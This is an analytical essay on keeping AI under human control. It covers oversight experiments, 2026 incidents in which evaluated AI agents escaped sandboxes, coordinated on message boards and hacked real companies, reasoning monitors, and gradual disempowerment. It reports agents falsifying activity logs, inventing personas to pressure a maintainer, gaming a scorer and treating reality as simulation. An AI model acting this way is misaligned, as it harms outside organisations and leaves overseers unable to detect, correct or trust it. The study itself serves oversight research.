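Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. If three reviewers each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they always err together. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI systems than for human researchers, because the systems share training data and often the model itself. Chen and colleagues accept the objection for work that is hard to check, and say they chose their ten faults because benchmarks can measure them.

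### Beyond tasks with known answers

Experimenters need known answers to score their results, so they can only use tasks that somebody can already check. Supervisors of a superintelligence would most need help with questions nobody can check, such as whether a plan will have disastrous effects in twenty years. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question has no clear-cut answer.

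The overseen systems also had little reason to mislead anyone beyond their assigned task. The 2023 student models weren't hiding anything. Debaters argued for false answers only because the experimenters had assigned them, and always faced an opponent whose task was to expose them. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The Google DeepMind team instructed some models to give wrong answers and found that training overrode the instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test. A system with a long-term goal of its own might do well in every experiment and behave differently afterwards.

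Burns and colleagues tested the widest gap between supervisor and system, using models whose training computation differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, and saw poor results on the task closest to alignment. The best results of 2026 come from narrower gaps, or from experiments in which a strong agent did research on small models. None of these experiments involved a system that exceeded its human supervisors at nearly everything.

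The usual reply is that oversight tools improve along with the models, so people overseeing a superintelligence would have critics and debaters nearly as capable as it is. There is evidence for this. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate in both debate studies of 2024, and the Guards gained more from general ability than the Houdinis did in three of the four games. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models were better at finding flaws but gave answers that were harder to criticise.

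Better tools narrow the gap between the last machine overseer and the system it oversees. They don't make people more capable, so a person still has to decide whether to believe the tools. That decision is easiest when a critic can produce evidence a person can verify, such as an input that makes a program fail. Nobody has found an equally simple way to show that a new model will remain safe once it has the power to resist correction.

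## What systems in use show about human control

In an oversight experiment, people decide in advance what a model may do, and they already know the right answers. Control can also fail when nobody is testing for it, as it did several times in 2026, when AI models under evaluation broke into the systems of real organisations. These incidents provide evidence about control outside the laboratory. So does the AI companies' own work, where models now do much of the programming and some of the research that goes into their successors.

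All the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into a mock target so that its developers can learn how much damage it could do. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop released models from hacking, to measure the model's full ability. That leaves the barrier around the test as the main protection.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that the company believed were working separately began to communicate and reached the internet. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was meant to have no internet access. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed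 some of this in late May. When the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service on 4 July, the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know the significance of what the team had seen. Staff closed the security holes they knew of, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations. The rebuild happened to wipe a message board that the agents had made in the service, but by 8 July they had made another.

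The evaluation contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 11 and 12 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had the answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

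Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of succeeding at their task, because the results would help the others.

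Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One held back for that reason until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", although no human had authorised anything. Other agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined it.

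Wijk and colleagues also found falsified entries in about 7% of the agents' activity records. The trials were small, and wherever the agents explained the falsification, the reason they gave was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But people would still need those records to reconstruct what happened.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its network, where agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. By then 69 days had passed since the first note and nine since the first break-in at Hugging Face. Activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply by 13 July, because many agents had reached the end of their runs and the others had found little they could use. OpenAI's staff stopped the intrusion into their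 own systems, but the attack on Hugging Face had mostly ended before they knew about it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the ordinary product's instructions and software. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

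The outside investigation had a limited scope. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, which excluded the first signs in May, the later intrusion into its own network and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had misled them on purpose, but they could not have finished the work in time without such help.

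### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, believed that the test machines had no internet connection, and the models' instructions stated this, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

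The first search also missed a case. In August, while gathering records for a review by METR, staff found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The cases ended differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it realised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran the software, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. The repository's automatic defences removed the software after about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, worked out that its target was real and stopped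 without being told to.

In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it was encouraged that its newest model, a research model, had stopped. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. The research model went on attacking in most of these reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify carrying on. It also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude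 said.

The researchers then built a simulated test that resembled the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. It is hard to tell whether the lower rate is progress, because the newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true.

Several of Anthropic's existing safeguards would have helped. For example, the filters on one released model would have blocked all three incidents reported in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those built by outside firms.

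### The British tests

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different mistake. They deliberately gave agents internet access so that the agents could download tools, and did not expect them to use it on real people. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run.

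In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic had reported that Claude neither hid its actions nor coordinated with other agents, but that finding covers only the company's own four cases.

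An alert about unusual data leaving AISI's systems exposed the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no real-world harm, but it writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Staff had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and AISI concluded that they had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

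### Meta and Google

On 5 August Meta became the third company to report a break-in. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error like Anthropic's. A source told CNN (2026) that Meta gives models limited internet access in some tests to imitate real threats, and that a rare "issue in the setup" had occurred this time. Meta said its model had not escaped a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack. According to Fortune (2026), the company was still investigating and promised a full retrospective.

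Google's case happened earlier but became public later. In May, during another of Irregular's tests, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies that it took to be part of the exercise. Irregular told the affected developers in late July. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, saying that the model stopped each time it realised the companies were real. She concluded that the events show the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) points out that Google did not publicly disclose the break-ins when it learned of them. Google confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them on 18 September.

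Anthropic's four cases, Meta's and Google's all come from tests by the same firm, which left internet access open by mistake. They are therefore closer to one failure of containment than to several independent ones. Without that barrier, models from the three developers behaved inconsistently.

### Models that developers held back

Developers can also exercise control by not releasing a model. In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had more trouble staying within the tasks they had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

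This is the year's clearest case of a developer finding a fault before release and acting on it at some commercial cost. But such tests catch only the faults they are designed to find. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how Mythos 5 would behave, partly because nobody had tried a test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

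A model can do harm without being released. The agents that led the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report is second-hand and gives no measurements to compare with the published incidents, so it is better evidence of insiders' fears than of the models' capabilities.

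### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of what people know about these incidents comes from the models' written reasoning, the notes a model produces while working on a task. Control after the fact therefore depends on monitorability, which is how well developers can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI's monitors worked well in hindsight because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning treated everything as simulated and led the monitor to do the same.

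Training can make a model's shortcuts harder to detect. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers therefore could not tell from the drop in open discussion alone whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

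The same accident happened at Anthropic, which reports that some of its training runs had mistakenly rewarded or penalised written reasoning, and that in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix this. Both companies knew the danger and were trying to avoid it, but an ordinary software error could still reduce how much they saw of what a model was doing, even if the model was no more capable or hostile.

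### How much AI research AI already does

In the incidents, models went beyond their instructions. Companies also deliberately give models more to do, and three have published figures on how much.

| Developer | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% completed unaided | Research tasks given to agents that would take a person two to four hours |
| Google, October 2026 | About 88% still needed a human | Code changes that a person had to steer or contribute to |
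| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | More than 80% came from Claude | Code going into the company's production systems |

OpenAI's figure, from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is the success rate only on tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. It had doubled from 23% in March, and it ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers handed over one in five tasks of this length, agents would be completing about 9% of all such tasks alone.

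The figures from Google and Anthropic could both be true of the same company, although they seem to conflict. If AI writes 90% of each of 100 equally long code changes, and a person redirects or edits 88 of them, then AI has written 90% of the code, but only 12 changes went through without being redirected or edited. Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. At Anthropic, engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the news site The Decoder notes that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

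None of these numbers measures control. A person may steer a code change without understanding it, and a company may delegate most of its programming and still be able to take the work back. The directors of the power grid in the earlier example lost practical control once nobody could still run the grid by hand. The equivalent figure for an AI company would be how much of the work its staff could still check or do themselves without the models, which no developer's headline figure measures.

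Companies are also delegating the checking to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer examines every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chat service. That makes it a useful addition to human review, but it would be a poor replacement, especially if the Claude that writes the code and the Claude that reviews it tend to miss the same things.

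*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It points out that developers will use their most advanced systems inside the company before anyone else sees them, and that hardly any rules govern this use. It warns that people could lose control if a company applied a misaligned system to its own AI research, and that a company could gather great power without outsiders noticing. Loss of control would be hard to reverse, because a system that helps to build its successor may pass on its faults. The paper illustrates its argument with scenarios and does not show that any company has reached this point. But the Hugging Face attack supports its premise, because an internal model unknown to outsiders did the damage.

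Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. It says today's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, but does not say they can build the next model alone.

### A warning, or a record of errors corrected

No one can work out from the public cases how often models break out. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had reported the attack, Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI, and Google spoke about its case after a newspaper had reported it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, even OpenAI's long account was incomplete. The Decoder reports that METR says it has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

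Where rates can be calculated, they differ enormously. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In the British tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The British agents had open internet access and a hard task that some of them wrongly believed had no permitted solution. The setting evidently matters so much that no single rate can measure how safe a model is.

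These incidents can be read as reassuring, because people regained control every time. They ended the runs, closed the security holes and told the organisations they could reach, and the damage was limited. Most of the causes were ordinary, such as an open connection, an impossible task or a monitor nobody had switched on, and engineers know how to fix those. The agents were only trying to pass a test, and no published account describes an agent fighting to keep itself running. They were also well short of superintelligence. OpenAI's agents got in each other's way and spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

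The other reading focuses on how long people took to find out. AISI's staff contained their problem within an hour of detecting it, but detection took up to three days. It took more than a week at OpenAI after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and about seven months in Anthropic's worst case. In several of these cases, people understood what the machines had done only long afterwards, as Wiener had feared. The delays did little lasting harm because the agents were only pursuing a higher score. A more capable system with a reason to avoid correction could use the same delay to make correction impossible.

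The evidence supports the first reading for the models of 2026 but gives little reason to extend it to much stronger ones. People corrected these errors after they happened, which works only while the system leaves them able to do so. The record is also biased towards success, since an error nobody has caught cannot appear in it. Anthropic's January case would still be missing if staff hadn't gone back to collect files for METR. METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Such a log would show whether detection times are shrinking as fast as the models are improving.

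## Losing influence while the machines obey

In each incident of 2026, a model did something that people had not wanted. But even if every machine did what its owner asked, people as a whole could gradually lose the ability to change where their society was heading.

The novelist E. M. Forster imagined this in his story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live alone in underground rooms and press buttons for food, music, medicine and conversation. The Machine that supplies all this never rebels. People come to serve it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Each worker knows more about his own task and less about his neighbour's, until nobody understands the whole. When the music goes wrong and the bathwater begins to smell, they complain and then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that mends the Machine needs mending, and nobody knows how. The Machine stops, and the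 only survivors are outcasts living on the surface.

Russell writes that if general-purpose AI succeeds, everyone could have an entire organisation of software agents and robots able to build bridges, run elections or teach children to read. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he warns that this could enfeeble people, because they would have little practical reason to learn what the machines already know. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning from earlier generations, since a civilisation had no other way to keep its knowledge in use. If one generation stopped learning, the next would have few people to learn from.

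Enfeeblement affects what people can do. It doesn't explain why governments and companies would stop serving them.

### Influence that comes from being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the question of why institutions serve people in the first place. Their argument has six steps:

1. States, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
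2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
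6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, with no practical way back.

In this account, competition is enough to shift authority from people to AI. Nobody decides to hand it over, and no AI has to seek it. A company that keeps people in jobs AI does better will lose customers to one that uses AI, and a general who waits for human decisions may lose to one who lets AI decide.

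Most people's economic influence comes from their wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites five economic studies that predict labour's share of income will fall steeply once machines can do every job better than people. The ability to work is spread fairly evenly because each person has only one brain. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated, and ownership of AI services even more so. Unless governments intervene, income will therefore move from most people to a small group of owners, and companies will produce what those owners want to buy.

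Culture has had a less obvious safeguard, because a belief that left its followers unable to work or raise children died out with them. Once nobody needs human labour, a group could adopt ruinous ideas without falling behind its rivals. Tom Davidson accepts this point in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, though he rejects much of the argument.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

To illustrate step 3, suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. AI then triples the country's output, while the share going to wages falls from 60% to 5%.

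| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax on capital income | 80 | 570 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 615 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

The government is now more than twice as rich, but it has much less reason to care how its citizens are doing. A school programme that costs 10 and raises wages by a tenth would once have brought in 18 in extra tax, but would now bring in only 4.5, less than it costs. A general strike used to threaten most of the government's revenue, but now threatens only 7%. The companies that own the AI can threaten nearly all the rest by moving abroad.

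A ruler who wants to break up a protest also needs soldiers who are willing to do it, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Machines that obey their owner would remove that check.

Citizens can still vote, but each remedy now depends on another system that is also changing. People without wages need state support at a time when the state relies on them less. They need reliable news to vote well, but AI produces more and more of what they read, often for the companies whose taxes fund the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another shifts the burden to the system doing the repair, and can't work if people are losing influence over all of them at once.

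### The evidence from oil

Some governments already live on income, usually from oil, that few of their citizens help to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their version of the AI argument "the intelligence curse" after the "resource curse" that such states are said to suffer.

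*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, overstates the parallel when it claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on their citizens. There is better evidence for a political effect. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews dozens of studies and finds that oil wealth helps autocratic governments survive. No country with a high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

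Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had challenged this after finding no resource curse in data going back to 1800. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments nationalising the industry in the 1970s and keeping the profits, most of which had previously gone to a handful of foreign companies.

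This supports the chain traced above, since oil seems to have protected autocrats only once it paid for their governments. But Ross finds no consensus on the mechanism. Rulers may survive because they needn't tax anyone, or because they can buy support. Oil also mainly keeps existing autocracies in place. The evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker, and the United States and Canada stayed democratic while producing plenty of oil throughout the period. The comparison is therefore more worrying for people living under autocrats now than for people in old democracies.

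In another respect, the comparison with oil states understates how much influence people could lose. An oil state still needs human soldiers, clerks and engineers, and AI could replace them too.

The oil record also complicates the usual remedy, which is to tax AI. *Position* proposes that governments do this early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that depends on an AI tax is a rentier state. If it left the money with the companies, as governments did with oil before the 1970s, the companies would hold the power instead. Paying the proceeds directly to citizens as a legal right might help, though a later government could repeal the right.

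### When it pays to manage without AI

People who can't live without AI can hardly threaten to switch it off. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a model from evolutionary biology to ask whether people would keep the ability to live without it.

In each human generation, people either maintain their own skills and equipment or rely on AI. Independence costs a fraction c of their offspring, whatever happens. Reliance costs nothing until AI fails, which happens with probability p per human generation, and then the people who relied on it leave no offspring at all. If a fraction f of a group stays independent, the group's size is multiplied by 1 − cf in a normal generation and by f(1 − c) when AI fails. Because growth compounds, the group that does best in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth:

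p × log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf).

This is greatest when f = p/c, or f = 1 if p/c is above 1. For example, with a 6% chance of failure and a cost of 30%, a fifth of the people stay independent. Like Forster's outcasts on the surface, they gain nothing from their independence until the machines fail.

Lo and Zhao then connect independence to control. People can penalise AI systems that serve themselves, for instance by denying them computing power, but the strength of the penalty depends on how many people could manage without the systems. The penalty works only if it costs an AI more growth than helping people would. If AI systems cannot cheat and people never misjudge them, control therefore survives when

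(p/c) × (penalty if everyone were independent) > (cost to an AI of helping people),

with p/c again capped at 1. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, independence costs 30%, helping people costs an AI 20% of its growth, and a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 50%. More than 40% of people must then stay independent, which requires AI to fail with a probability above 12% per human generation.

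The next table applies these numbers to a world where 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, or about one every six months.

| Chance of failure per AI generation | Chance per human generation | People who stay independent | Penalty they can impose | Above the 20% needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.2% | 10% | 32% | 16% | No |
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 8% | 4% | No |

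Control fails in the two rows where AI is more reliable. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.2% would make every generation safer, but it would also remove much of the reason to keep the skills that control depends on. The company that runs the power grid faces the same choice when it decides whether to keep paying human dispatchers, and a rival that dismisses its dispatchers will have lower costs every year until the AI fails.

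The result also depends on failures being ruinous. If dependent people lost only half of their offspring in a failure, the same method would give an independent share of zero in every row. A series of mild failures might therefore not lead people to keep their skills.

Raising the penalty doesn't always help either. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, people misjudge one AI in ten, and helpful systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, an AI gains by ignoring people. Above it, systems that only look helpful do better, because genuinely helpful ones lose too much from mistaken punishment.

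Human populations evolve too slowly for this to literally describe the next few decades. It makes more sense if "offspring" means companies or towns that others imitate, since habits can spread that way within years. The model also leaves out foresight. A government that expected a failure could require grid companies to keep their dispatchers. Lo and Zhao conclude that control may need institutions that preserve more independence than it is in individuals' interest to keep.

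### Advisers, owners and voters

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence. People who own capital would still receive income from it, and AI could invest that income for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group. He guesses that a scenario in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

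This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But it offers little to people without capital, who might find a society run by a few hundred owners and officials as hard to correct as one run by machines.

Davidson also argues that leaders with truthful and extremely capable AI advisers would see the danger coming. Only a few states and companies would need to agree to avoid it, and the advisers could help them negotiate. But such advisers can only help people who want to hear the truth, and Davidson himself sketches a world in which most people don't. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, who come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on honest assistants use AI less and fall behind. Even good advice may not change what a leader does. A president who learns that automating the army will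 weaken citizens in thirty years may still do it if a rival is doing the same.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But voters, like the grid company's board, could keep their legal authority after losing the practical ability to use it. Similarly, Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer decides how to spend the money.

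British kings, however, lost their power only after a civil war, the execution of one king and the overthrow of another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a related objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people who expect to lose influence will organise and fight, and the upheaval may come before the technology does. The trend could then branch or reverse.

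He is right that the argument leaves out resistance, and history gives good reason to expect some. But resistance also depends on the people resisting being needed, and a general strike loses most of its force once wages supply little of the government's revenue. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is still small and hard to prove.

### Whether people could recover their influence

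Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as effectively irreversible, but their argument for this is weaker than their argument for the drift itself. Davidson replies that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. The oil record also suggests that such effects depend on arrangements people can change, since oil's effect on democracy appeared only after governments changed who received the profits.

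Lo and Zhao's wider model gives a clearer condition for irreversibility. In it, AI activity can help or harm human population growth, and people help restore AI systems after failures. If the systems can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population makes AI decline too, and the human population then recovers. If they can, AI may keep growing while the human population falls to zero. Even then, the outcome can depend on chance. In 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations in 52% of cases. Frequent early AI failures could help people by slowing AI's growth.

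When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, AI helped people enough to sustain them in 2.4% of cases. When people also rewarded helpful AI in normal times, the figure rose to 36%, and with more favourable assumptions about four other quantities it reached 99.7%. These percentages mainly reflect the ranges chosen for the assumptions, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading them as probabilities.

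The speed is just as uncertain. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that a massive transformation might come soon, though it finds the economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI systems that people had made helpful through control took 12 to 45 human generations after control ended to drift close to their long-run behaviour. The causal argument and the model make it plausible that people could lose control without any machine disobeying. To estimate how likely that is, researchers would need to know how often AI fails badly enough to give an advantage to people who can manage without it. Lo and Zhao say that no record of such failures exists.

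## Scenarios of a good outcome

Forster's story and the argument about gradual disempowerment describe how people could lose control of their future. Other writers have tried to describe how things could go well. Some write scenarios, which are dated stories in which each event helps cause the next.

Writing a plan as a story exposes its gaps. Suppose somebody proposes requiring grid companies to keep enough human dispatchers to run the grid without AI. In the story, parliament passes the law in 2027 and each company keeps fifty dispatchers. By 2032, no dispatcher has handled a real fault for five years, because the AI has handled every one. The writer must add regular drills and find somebody to pay for them, or admit that the plan fails.

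The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI progress, uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the group's view that most AI policy proposals fail this test. Other groups write several stories and test a policy against each. *Advanced AI* (2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, includes one in which private funding for huge training facilities dries up. A policy that makes sense only if AI advances rapidly would be wasted in that future.

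### Who has the last word

Equally pleasant futures can differ greatly in who is in charge. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures, from utopias to extinction. The table sorts those that somebody might call good by who makes the final decision when people and machines disagree.

| Final authority | How it works | Nearest of Tegmark's futures |
|---|---|---|
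| People with limited tools | AI does particular jobs, and nobody uses a superintelligence to run things | "Gatekeeper": an AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible |
| People aided by superintelligence | Superintelligent systems follow instructions | "Enslaved god": people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth |
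| People and AI together | Both live under shared rules | "Libertarian utopia": property rights keep the peace between people and machines |
| AI ruling benevolently | AI decides, for people's good | "Benevolent dictator", which rules openly, and "protector god", which hides so well that many doubt it exists |
| Enhanced humans | People become more capable themselves | "Egalitarian utopia": humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live without private property |

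The gatekeeper does not fit well in its row, because the AI overrules everyone on one question. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith stays closer to the idea of limited tools. He argues that people could get some of the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents, and give up others for safety.

In *What Success Might Look Like*, a woman called Alice runs a company with the help of a superintelligent AI, in an economy full of others like it. She remains "meaningfully in control" because developers have trained the AIs to follow instructions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a similar future in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten, while elected governments carried on. But he also speculated that AI systems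 might one day run the economy and distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. That would bring his future much closer to rule by AI, and the essay mostly leaves open who could overrule the AIs.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose postponing the choice through a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and then spends a long time, perhaps many generations, working out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. People would keep final authority in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson objected that preventing anyone from acting during the wait would require something like a world government. The objection matters especially for AI, because one country that acted early could end the reflection for all the others.

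### AI 2027 and its two endings

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario they meant as a forecast, not a recommendation. In it, a fictional American company automates AI research in 2027, and its models improve very quickly. Then staff find evidence that the newest model is working against them. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only months behind.

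In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model. The model builds a successor that is loyal to it and not to people, and in 2030, once robots can do without human workers, the machines kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee locks the model down and has a safer one built, whose reasoning people can read. This leads to a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Even the better ending therefore solves Russell's problem only for a few people.

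According to Hamamoto, the forecasters found in February 2026 that AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had assumed.

### The deal in AI 2040

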